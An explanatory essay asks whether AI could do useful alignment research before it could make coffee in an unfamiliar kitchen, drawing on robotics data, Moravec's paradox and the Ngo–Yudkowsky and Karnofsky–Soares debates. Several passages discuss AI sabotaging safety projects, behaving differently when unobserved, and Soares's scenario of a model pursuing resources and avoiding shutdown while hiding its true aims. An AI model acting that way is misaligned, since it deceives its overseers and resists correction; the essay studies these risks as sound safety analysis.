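# Could an AI Contribute to Alignment Research Before It Could Do a Simple, Long Physical Task?

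## What exactly is being asked?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of it is experimental machine learning. Researchers study what the parts of a neural network compute (interpretability), test whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, and look for training methods that don't reward a model for merely looking good to its graders. Some of it is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as how to design a machine that lets people switch it off even when that would leave its task unfinished.

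Many people in the field hope that AI systems will do a large share of this work, mostly because safety work will otherwise fall behind as AI increasingly helps to build stronger AI. The essay *AI for AI safety* expects falling behind to end in disaster, at least if the alignment problem turns out to be fairly hard and developers do not hold back. An April 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI makes AI more capable, and in the other, it improves alignment methods, risk evaluation and governance. The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capability loop at every stage. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discusses relying "substantially" on automated alignment research, and worries that AI systems might sabotage the first important projects they are given.

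Could an AI contribute to alignment research before it could carry out a simple, long physical task, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen? The question in that form has no known author, but it extends an older argument about whether research ability comes with agency, roughly the capacity to pursue large goals over long periods. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had that argument in September 2021. Ngo thought alignment breakthroughs might need less agency than seizing power does, while Yudkowsky thought the two had far more in common than people suppose. The closest version of the present question is in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), an account by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, of an exchange with Soares, also of MIRI. Karnofsky pictured AIs doing really useful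 alignment work while still "basically silly in many important ways", by which he meant that they reasoned poorly in some fairly easy domains. Failing to make coffee is a natural extension of his idea, not his own example.

In this discussion, a capability level is the set of tasks a system can do at a stated reliability, with stated tools and a stated amount of effort spent on getting its best performance, rather than a point on a single scale. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, predicts that weak AIs will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". With such a mix, we can't infer that an AI will manage the physical task first just because most people would say research is harder. The answer depends heavily on what counts as contributing to research and what counts as being unable to do the physical task.

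### Three grades of contribution

The lowest grade of contribution is assisting, in which a human researcher decides what to do and checks the result, while the system speeds up the work. Code completion is a clear example. Karnofsky and Soares agree that the AI they are arguing about must be more than "something like CoPilot", a tool that suggests the next lines of a program.

A system reaches the middle grade when it can take a well-specified problem and return a solution without further help. For example, Karnofsky imagines a system that takes the procedure a team used to work out what ten neurons in a network respond to, and applies it to a thousand more. The system is given the method and the neurons, and anyone can tell when the job is finished. Formal proof is an even clearer case, because a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some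 theorem would save the world, building a theorem-prover would immediately become the obvious thing to work on. But he saw no significant overlap between proving a theorem and helping to solve alignment. In science, people have to understand and judge the answer, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually devise experiments to distinguish between them.

The highest grade is setting the direction, which means finding new problems and ideas that change the field. Karnofsky illustrates it with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who has decoded every neuron in a network and must now work out how they fit together, with little guidance from her plan. An AI that had learned only the surface of her work might go back and decode the first neuron again. A researcher commenting on the post gave a real example, in which someone spends several weeks trying to show that a certain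 distribution must take a specific form, becomes increasingly convinced that it doesn't, and then steps back to ask why that form had seemed worth having and whether a weaker property would do.

There is no agreed test for the top grade. Karnofsky proposed one in which an AI must be the leading contributor to a paper about as impressive as the lower end of a list of respected alignment papers, and must get there by wrestling with the problem rather than by a "weird trick". Soares, who considers a lot of what passes for alignment work hopeless, doubted that the two of them would interpret the results the same way. The top grade is also hard to separate from the middle one. A comment on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that routine experiments depend on conceptual work, because researchers often fail to measure what they think they are measuring, and it takes conceptual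 thought to notice. If so, a system that only solves set problems could save people years of labour but would still leave them the scarcest part of the work, which is judging whether the problems were the right ones.

### Which physical task?

A simple physical task is one that most adults can do without training. The usual candidate is the coffee test, credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) traces it to Wozniak's 2007 prediction that robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee. In Analytics India Magazine's version, the robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and the ingredients, and brews a decent cup. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* requires a robot to make coffee in any randomly chosen home, and treats this as a special case of AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's broader test of whether machines can do the jobs people are paid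 for.

The word "any" makes the test much harder. A system could demonstrate making one cup of coffee in one kitchen years before it could reliably make coffee in any kitchen. The test doesn't take long, but it counts as a long-horizon task because its steps depend on one another and whoever does it has to recover from setbacks, such as finding plates in the first cupboard.

Soares has explained alignment with a different chore, from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. This is physically easier than making coffee, because the broom repeats the same trip with a bucket and a spill on one trip hardly affects the next. But a broom that scores points only for a full cauldron has a reason to keep pouring, since another bucket might raise the probability that the cauldron is full slightly above 99.9 per cent. The broom floods the workshop because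 it has the wrong goal, not because it lacks ability, so the story explains misplaced goals well but is a poor guide to what a machine cannot do.

Yudkowsky's strawberry task is to place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells, though not of molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires a very capable AI, and stopping afterward shows that its makers can direct it. No human can do the task, but people already contribute to alignment research, so using it as the physical task would make the answer trivially yes. Making coffee is a better test, and similar household work, such as clearing a table or doing a load of laundry, would also work.

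### Losing the thread, or lacking the skill

A robot may fail to make the coffee because it loses track of what it has done, or because it carries on after a mistake as though nothing had happened. Ngo described an agent with this kind of problem, which could run experiments well for hours or days but became incoherent after a week or a month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of "executive functioning", such as deliberate efforts to stay on task.

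The other possibility is that the robot lacks bodily skill, which includes seeing and touching as well as moving. The Queensland Brain Institute lists turning on a tap and folding a towel among the things computers have struggled with. It says that robots are agile enough but have trouble making sense of their surroundings. Turning on a tap takes only a second or two, so a robot has little chance to lose track of what it is doing.

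Plenty of long tasks need no body at all. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an essay by Soares, mentions large engineering projects and a long book series with lots of foreshadowing. Sorting tasks both ways gives four boxes:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | Completing a function in a program; describing what one neuron responds to | Carrying a research project from idea to result; writing a long book series |
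| **Physical** | Turning on a tap; folding a towel | Making coffee in a strange house; doing the laundry |

Ambitious research is a long task that doesn't require bodily skill. A system that can't stay on track through long tasks would fail at both physical work and research of this kind, and could do little more than assist researchers and solve short problems it is given. A system that lacks only bodily skill would fail at physical tasks, but might still be able to do ambitious research. So anyone who expects an AI to do serious research before it can make coffee has to expect that it will fail to make coffee because it lacks bodily skill.

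The difference in length supports the same conclusion. A research project takes weeks and making a cup of coffee takes minutes, so a system that can stay on task throughout the project should be able to do so long enough to make coffee. This is only suggestive, because staying on task may not be a single skill. A system might keep a large program in order for days and still lose track of which cupboards it had opened. Soares also treats the difference between short and long tasks as a matter of degree, since chess is longer than some games and computers play it well.

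### What "could not" assumes

A language model with no robot attached cannot lift a cup, and nobody learns anything from that. The claim becomes interesting only once it says what the model has to work with. The options run from arrangements in which the model must supply all the bodily skill to one in which it supplies none:

- The model sends bare motor commands, setting the position or force of each joint many times a second.
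- The model writes code to run the robot, calling on whatever software for vision or grasping a programmer would have to hand.
- The model trains a controller, typically in simulation, and this separate neural network then drives the body.
- The model directs a pretrained policy, a network that someone else has already trained to turn commands such as "pick up the mug" into movement. When such a network works from camera images and a written instruction, it is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.
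- The model tells a person what to do.

Requiring the model to produce bare motor commands is an odd standard, since adults who make coffee every morning could not write down the forces their own joints apply. People have something like a ready-made controller, so letting the model use a pretrained policy is the closest match to the human case. If the model may train its own controller, "could not" needs a time limit, because building controllers is itself machine-learning research and a system good enough at research might make up its missing skill.

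The blogger philh informally tried the last arrangement in *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, acting as the robot in a London flat by sending photographs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and following its directions. The model had trouble finding the kitchen. It mistook a Thermos mug for a French press, and cocoa for instant coffee, even though the instant coffee was right beside it. It settled for heating water in a saucepan and never requested a photo of the counter where the kettle was. The attempt did produce coffee, but the model needed a fair amount of help.

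One commenter used this to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI completes half the time. The commenter counted three mistakes that needed human help in a job that might take an experienced person seven minutes, or about one mistake every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/2.3), which falls to a half at about 1.6 minutes. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 33 seconds to eight minutes, because the estimate is based on making a single cup of coffee.

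A human supplied the hands, so clumsiness cannot explain the trouble. Poor vision explains much of it. The rest looks like a failure to explore the flat or to keep a consistent picture of it. That doesn't fit neatly under either of the two reasons for failure, which suggests that real cases will often mix them. Other readers tried newer models in their own kitchens. One reported that GPT-5.5 completed the task in six minutes with a single plausible mistake. Another found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly. In one exchange, the model repeatedly identified the wrong button as the power switch, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken. These are anecdotes from different homes, and each helper decided how lenient to be.

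"Could not" also differs from "does not yet". In 2021 Yudkowsky said it would not be surprising if the world ended before self-driving cars went on mass sale. In some of the scenarios he had in mind, AI companies could have built prototype drivers if they had spent time on it, but public caution about the new technology would have kept the cars off the market. A shortage of coffee-making robots could likewise mean that few people had tried to build them, or that the hardware cost too much. A testable claim would be something like "the system fails in more than half of the unfamiliar kitchens it enters, even when it directs the best available pretrained policy and has had a month of engineering effort."

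### Possible, expected, or long enough to use

There remains the word "could" in the question itself, which covers three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim, that such a capability level is possible in principle, is easy to grant. Yudkowsky, by far the more pessimistic participant in the 2021 dialogue, said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, and that someone with a perfect textbook from the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. A scientist with paralysis may do excellent research but be unable to lift a kettle. This example also shows how much the access condition matters, since the same scientist could easily talk a helper through making the coffee.

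A stronger claim is that the level will occur on the actual path of AI development, given the methods developers use and the products they want to sell. Yudkowsky stressed to Ngo that the concern was "what happens first", rather than what someone could build in principle. He argued that although an engineer could in theory make a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones, the first system trained to drive red cars well will drive blue cars too. The stronger claim therefore depends on whether research and kitchen work are as similar as driving red cars and driving blue ones, or whether they use abilities that training can supply separately.

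The strongest claim is that the gap between an AI reaching a stated level of research contribution and an AI becoming competent at simple, long physical tasks will be long enough to use. A gap of three weeks would settle which came first but would be too short to help anyone. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists running out of time as a serious way the effort could fail, even with a capable automated researcher. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the world would spend less than five years with AI of roughly human ability before reaching AI that could destroy the world if someone turned up the power.

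*AI for AI safety* uses the term "sweet spot" for the period that matters most, when AI can greatly improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. It is doubtful that this period would last long. It also need not end when the gap does. The sweet spot ends when AI becomes able to disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place, which could happen before AI can make coffee or years after.

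## Why might research ability come first?

### Ngo's case

In the 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he thought evolution had shaped our brains "very little for doing science", because our ancestors spent their days surviving and social life rewarded those who gained power over others. He concluded that an AI at Einstein's level in science should be significantly easier to build than one at the same level in taking over the world. In Filan's later interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he made the argument in terms of comparative advantage. He said that humans are strong at expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting, but have no such specialisation in mathematics or in reasoning about alignment. He therefore hoped that AIs would overtake us at the useful and less worrying things first.

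He also thought that training largely determines which traits appear. An AI trained to answer questions, with little contact with the physical world, would lack many of the traits needed to achieve goals there, because training would barely have rewarded them. The agent he imagined losing coherence after a week was an example, since he treated long-term memory as a specific skill that nobody had trained the agent to have. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this view, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He added that he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had needed to train language models to act in complex environments before the models could reason.

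Yudkowsky thought Ngo would overestimate how separable such skills are until he knew what they had in common. Ngo replied that ignorance also biases people the other way, because we lump abilities together when we don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky conceded this point, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any sentient being both sees and hears.

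Ngo's ordering concerned agency rather than physical ability, and making coffee takes hardly any agency. On length alone, his views suggest that AI would make coffee before it could do long-term research. In the interview, he expected AIs to beat people at tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could manage tasks of six months or a year, and he put long-term research in the second group. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) ranked only cognitive tasks by length. In a separate list of things the best humans would probably still do better at the end of 2025, he included both scientific breakthroughs and typical manual labour, but he didn't say where AI would overtake them first.

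The physical version of the ordering needs two claims that Ngo didn't make: that training on text, code and mathematics doesn't teach an AI to see, touch and move, and that these skills are slower or more expensive to train than research skill. Ngo hinted at the first in the dialogue, calling the video and audio from a body that one is piloting "very very different" from a file of Large Hadron Collider results, and thought an AI scientist could plausibly learn from data more like the file. We have to look to robotics for evidence on the second.

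### Moravec's paradox

Robotics researchers found early on that computers were better at reasoning than at simple physical tasks. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalled that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old child. They took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Moravec's university, Carnegie Mellon, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the best robotic system for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

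This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa, is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at it. We don't appreciate the skill because every human and most animals share it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought we are not very good at it in absolute terms, but before computers we had nothing better to compare ourselves with. His explanation is close to Ngo's premise about evolution, and it does cover physical skills.

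Moravec judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. By comparing the retina's circuitry with computer-vision programs, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to researchers, and predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's power in the 2020s.

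If a lack of computing power were the whole explanation, the paradox should be over by now. A good gaming graphics card performs more than ten trillion operations a second, and Moravec had expected the first general-purpose robots, including some that cooked gourmet meals, between about 2000 and 2010. The evolutionary account also only partly explains the paradox. It explains why evolution took a long time to find a skill, but a network that learns from examples doesn't have to repeat that search if examples are available.

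The paradox is also hard to apply to research because Moravec did not think all kinds of thinking were easy for computers. He complained that AI programs had no common sense, so that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he grouped common sense with perception and movement among the things computers did a million times worse than people. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense, while robots still struggle with cupboards. The most likely reason is that people have written down a great deal of what they know about bicycles and medicine, but almost nothing about how hard to grip a mug.

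### The data gap

GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Any passage can serve as a training example, because developers can show the model the beginning and have it predict the rest. Proofs and programs are especially useful for learning research because they are direct examples of what the model will have to produce. A video of someone pouring coffee, by contrast, doesn't record the forces in the wrist. To learn as directly from a recording, a robot needs one that pairs its camera footage with what its motors do. Developers usually get such recordings through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control.

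Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to measure this difference in training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at that time held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

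He didn't mean this as a forecast, and the rate has risen a great deal since August 2025, mostly because companies have begun to record people instead of robots. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) reports that one firm, Micro1, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming their housework with cameras strapped to their heads. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 18 years' worth. The chip company NVIDIA has a million hours of people's movements, with head and hand positions tracked. It released a tenth of them in November 2026, according to O'Shei (2026) in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. Generalist, a robotics start-up, trained its model GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of data from devices people wore while working. By contrast, the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks has 3,500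 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

| Data | Hours | Years, played day and night | Robot's own movements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest open robot dataset (Understanding AI) | 3,500 | 0.4 | Yes |
| NVIDIA, public part (O’Shei) | 100,000 | 11 | No |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | over 500,000 | over 57 | No |
| NVIDIA, whole collection (O’Shei) | 1,000,000 | 114 | No |
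| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | about 880 million | 100,000 | Not applicable |

The shortfall has dropped in fifteen months from 100,000-fold to a little under 1,000-fold if recordings of people count in full, but they probably don't. O'Shei notes that such video lacks joint torques and touch, and does not reflect the limits of any particular robot's wrist or gripper. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) notes that EgoScale, which reported gains from human video, also used matched human and robot demonstrations, followed by more training on robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model that learned from 50,000 hours of human video and then from robot data. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time in tidy test scenes but only 69 per cent when the testers randomised them. That drop matters because a robot working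 in a stranger's kitchen would also face a scene it could not predict.

It is also unclear how much data a robot needs. Arian Sadeghi of Micro1 told Yang that household chores alone would take "probably billions of hours". One billion hours is about 114,000 years, close to Goldberg's figure, though Sadeghi's company sells this kind of data and he was guessing. Micro1 alone would need around 520 years to collect that much, but a hundred such firms could do it in about five. Teleoperation is more expensive, but its cost fell from roughly $340 an hour in early 2024 to $118 in March 2026, according to Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026). At the lower price, filling Goldberg's entire gap with real robot data would cost a little over $100 billion. That is a huge sum, but it means that closing the gap depends more on money and organisation than on waiting thousands of years.

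The boldest reply to Goldberg comes from Generalist. When the company had 270,000 hours of data, it announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was no longer limited by data. Its results with GEN-1, from April 2026, give this some support. After learning from people, the model needed only about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99 per cent success on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. Models without the earlier training averaged 19 per cent. If an hour is enough, comparing total quantities of data is misleading, because a robot might never need as much as a chatbot. But these jobs were repetitive, and the company says not every task it tried reached such rates. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also doesn't get an hour of practice on the job.

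### Practice and simulation

AI systems can learn from practice as well as from recorded examples, and practice is easy to run at scale in code and mathematics. A developer can give a model one problem, let it try a thousand solutions in parallel, and grade them all with a test suite or a proof checker. Every attempt starts from an identical state, and a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up. Google DeepMind used the same advantage in the board game Go, where a program surpassed the best human players after playing millions of games against itself.

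Physical practice is much slower. Tech Times reports that Google's robotics team trained a model called RT-1 on 130,000 recorded movements, which 13 robots took 17 months to collect in an office kitchen. That is about 19 movements per robot per day. Robots also wear out, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt.

Robots can learn some skills well by practising in simulation. Moravec imagined this in 1991, with a robot that rehearses making beef Stroganoff in a simulated kitchen and learns each time it bangs its elbow on a cabinet. The company Figure taught its humanoid to walk using a virtual copy of the robot in a physics simulator. Goldberg says simulation is good enough for flying, walking and even backflips, but calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The result of gripping something depends on changing contact between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations,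 and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, so a simulation can look perfect and still teach the wrong thing. Tech Times lists damp surfaces, soft fabric and half-filled cups among the things that simulators get wrong, and making coffee is likely to involve at least two of these.

Internet video is not an easy substitute. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, by Goldberg's count, but recovering precise finger movements from a flat image is an unsolved problem, and he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. He places more hope in robots that collect data while doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. This works because the packages vary but the job and the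 surroundings hardly change. A household robot can't collect data this way until it is already somewhat useful in households. Deepak Pathak, the head of the start-up Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Once a company's robots are that useful, though, they could improve quickly.

AI can get feedback on set problems quickly and easily, which is a strong reason to expect it to solve them before it can work in a kitchen. This is a weaker reason to expect research as a whole to come first, because some alignment experiments require days of training before they produce a result, and no checker can grade the choice of what to study. A robot can check whether there is coffee in the cup, so the physical task may even have a clearer signal of success than choosing a research direction.

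### Reaction time

A proof stays where it is while a mathematician thinks, whereas a robot on two legs may fall over. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, estimated that a language model driving a walking robot's joints in real time would have to issue about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Current models, without stopping to reason, manage between 0.2 and 0.4 a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. To find how much faster they would have to become, we divide one rate by the other:

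83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208, and 83 ÷ 0.2 = 415.

So the models are roughly 200 to 400 times too slow, and closing the gap would take about eight or nine doublings of speed. Images and reasoning slow them further. In these experiments, a model that reasons at length typically took 15 to 60 seconds per command, which is at least 1,200 times too slow.

These numbers matter less for making coffee than they may seem to. An arm bolted to a counter doesn't fall over while it waits for the model's next command, and Berman and colleagues did not even pause the simulator in their tests with an arm. With images, a command usually took 5 to 15 seconds, so a job of 100 commands would take between 8 and 25 minutes, which is slow but would still get the coffee made. For a robot with legs, a pretrained policy can handle the balancing at full speed while the language model only chooses the walking direction.

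A faster model would not be enough either. When the researchers stopped the simulated clock between commands, so that speed no longer mattered, models that had to control the joints directly still mostly failed. Slowness is a good explanation of why a language model can't steer a humanoid's motors directly today, but it is the weakest reason considered here for expecting research ability to come first, because engineers can already work around it.

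### Compounding errors

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single failure ruins the whole attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. With 99 per cent reliability over 100 steps, this comes to

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it will fail a 100-step task nearly two times out of three. Berman and colleagues found that their robot tasks could take hundreds of precise commands. Over 300 steps, the system's chance of success falls to about 5 per cent.

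Now suppose that the system notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps becomes

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

All of the improvement comes from recovering from errors, since the system is no more skilful at any single step than before. A domain in which errors are easy to catch and undo therefore has a very large advantage.

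Errors are easier to detect and undo in software than in a kitchen. When a program won't compile, the compiler usually reports an error with a line number, and tests catch many of the remaining mistakes. The programmer can work on a copy and restore the last good version exactly. A robot making coffee with a poor sense of touch may not detect that the filter has slipped until there are grounds in the cup, and it can't undo some errors, such as breaking a jug. Problems in the physical world are also harder to foresee. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec complained that a mobile robot is free to roam the world "looking for just the combination that will mess up your plan".

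The calculation understates how well robots would do, however, because most kitchen mistakes can be corrected. A robot that misses the handle can reach for it again. Berman and colleagues note that an error at any stage can make an attempt to move an object fail, but the robot can usually correct it. Generalist reports that when someone knocked a washer out of position in GEN-1's grip, the robot would put it down and pick it up again, or shift it with its other hand, without having trained for that situation.

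Research contains errors that no compiler will catch. A bug in the data can produce a plausible graph, and a test for deception may instead measure whether the model recognises the test. Research projects are also longer. If one takes 1,000 steps instead of 100, and the system again catches nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, the same as for the coffee-maker that catches no errors. To get back to 90 per cent, the AI researcher would have to catch 99 errors in 100. Long tasks may also be harder because, as Ngo argued, the longer a model works, the further it drifts from the situations it encountered in training.

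People can shorten the chain of steps an AI must complete on its own by dividing a project into pieces and checking each one before the next begins. Where the pieces are short and the checks are good, as in much coding and formal mathematics, an AI could plausibly do valuable work well before it could reliably do a simple, long physical task. If nobody can check the pieces, the AI has to complete all 1,000 steps on its own.

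## Why might the two abilities arrive together, or in the opposite order?

### Red cars, blue cars and handaxes

Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars was about training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, would find much the same patterns for either colour, so developers could at most teach the finished system to refuse blue cars. When he and Ngo discussed mathematics, Yudkowsky extended the point to abilities that look far less alike. He said that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to chipping handaxes and to one another, and that anyone who understood this would find it more plausible that an AI's skill at theorems could carry over to handaxes. Chipping a handaxe is a fairly long physical task, so this is the closest the dialogue comes to the coffee test.

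The common element, as Yudkowsky described it, is search. A system looks for something that, once fed through some process, gives a result with a high score. In symbols, it looks for the *x* that makes

*s*(*f*(*x*))

as large as possible, where *f* turns an action into its result and *s* scores the result. In theorem-proving, *x* is a string of symbols, and a proof checker does the work of both *f* and *s*. In an experiment, *x* is the set-up, *f* is whatever nature does with it, and *s* measures how well the outcome tells rival hypotheses apart. In coffee-making, *x* is a series of movements, *f* is how the kitchen responds, and *s* depends on what ends up in the cup.

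A system that searches well can set subgoals and abandon dead ends in all three cases. But each case has a different *f*, and a system can't learn from proofs how far it can tip a full jug before the water spills. The shortage of robot data is largely a shortage of examples of *f* for kitchens. Searching well is of limited help when the system can't predict what a movement will do.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports this distinction. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he noted that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He took this as a hint of general intelligence, since we design cars with brains that evolved for other purposes. But the same observation implies that the brain does have special machinery for seeing and for coordinating movement. If the brain is any guide, designing a car and proving a theorem draw on a common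 core, while pouring coffee needs some of that core and a lot of other machinery.

Yudkowsky thought science was harder to separate from this core than theorem-proving was. He suspected that an AI asked to solve alignment would need to model human psychology "in tremendous detail". Even to invent a hypothesis, it has to model the real world. To plan an experiment, it has to work out which set-up would give different results under different hypotheses and whether the information would be worth the effort.

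Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that hardly differ from mathematics to "humans running around in physical bodies". Yudkowsky answered that the amount of modelling matters less than the faculties needed to do any of it. He compared this to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when producing one would not have been much easier than producing a hundred million. He conceded that an AI restricted to observations it had no part in producing, such as data from someone else's particle collider, might be less dangerous than one doing active science, but he could think of no way to save the world with it.

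Alignment research doesn't fit neatly on Ngo's scale. An interpretability experiment is active science, since the researcher changes part of a network and observes what happens, but it runs entirely on a computer. An AI could become very good at forming hypotheses and planning experiments without ever handling a physical object. Yudkowsky's points are therefore a good reason to expect a strong alignment researcher to be a strong planner, but they give little reason to expect it to be good at physical tasks such as using a kettle.

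He also responded to Ngo's example of an agent that loses coherence after a week because nobody trained it for longer. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model, had learned from sequences of roughly 380 tokens and then worked on sequences of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase and expected a hundredfold one eventually. If persistence increases in the same way, AI could make coffee before it could do research. A tenfold increase from five minutes gives it enough time to make coffee in most kitchens, while the same increase from an hour is still well short of a research project.

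The sharpest disagreement came two months later, when Shah and Yudkowsky exchanged emails. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had drafted a summary in which Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI running on shallow rules of thumb could do alignment research better than humans. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible. Such systems would be dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however they did it, and wanting a safely weak system for so strong a task was like asking for "nonwet water". (He also asked people not to call any of this his main argument, since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions.)

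Shah expected the rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to real planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, AI could be a useful researcher but a mediocre planner for a long time. If the change is sharp, AI may gain the planning needed for research and for housework at almost the same time, leaving only the physical skills to add. Yudkowsky doesn't say in his email how long adding them would take, but an AI's work can be lethally powerful without them.

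### Imitating Alice

Soares gave a more detailed version of the shared-core argument in his exchange with Karnofsky, which concerned research that sets the direction of the field. He thinks such research depends on convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. To get at the mechanism, the two men worked through an imaginary training run, which *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* presents as an illustration rather than a realistic plan:

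1. Developers build a network about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text. Karnofsky and Soares simply assume that it will at some point acquire the raw ability to stand in for today's best alignment researchers.
2. At first its guesses about Alice, the researcher in Karnofsky's example, are close to random. It improves by learning shallow facts, such as that her favourite colour is blue, or that she moves on to another neuron when she finishes one.
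3. These easy gains run out. To improve further, the network has to predict what Alice does when her plan gives her little guidance.
4. According to Soares, Alice gets through such moments by asking what she is really trying to achieve, gaining knowledge that would help with almost anything, and finding and removing obstacles. Training strengthens whatever parts of the network do the same, because they help it to predict many other people as well.
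5. Developers use a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes of training by reward, to make the network act exactly as a chosen researcher would.

A network that fails at the fourth step works without direction, like the imitator that goes back and decodes its first neuron again. A network that completes the step can keep working beyond anything in its training, but Soares expects it to keep reflecting on its aims and removing obstacles to whatever those aims have become. He meant reflection in the sense of developing new concepts and ways of thinking, as human researchers do, rather than rewriting its own code.

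Karnofsky chose imitation because he considered it near the safe end of the range. Human researchers also gather resources and keep their options open, but they don't do obviously terrible things, so a faithful copy of one should be safe. If a run like this had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would seriously consider the possibility that developers would get lucky with the first powerful systems. At 10 per cent or less, he would think they needed a big advance in interpretability, oversight or training.

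Soares was about 85 per cent confident that the danger was real. He expected the network to learn the useful subgoals long before it learned reliable restraint, because text has many examples of people pursuing such subgoals but few comparable lessons in restraint. Alice doesn't murder people to fund her research, but someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips would also avoid murder because it would be a poor move, so the network never has to work out from the text which kind of person she is. A system that is bad at gaining options can also notice that it has few, but nothing similar alerts it when its restraint fails.

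He said his confidence came from a game he had played against himself. One player describes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, the other names training data that would have corrected the fault, and they continue until one of them has to propose something far-fetched. He admitted the game was tricky because the players make everything up. Karnofsky didn't trust Soares to have thought about this as well as Soares believed he had. Karnofsky didn't think creative work required the moves Soares described, and he saw no need for an excellent alignment researcher to be very reflective. He also thought, though he was far from sure, that several machine-learning researchers, including Paul Christiano, understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. Still, he allowed that someone who had studied the question in more detail might reasonably be 70 per cent confident in Soares's view.

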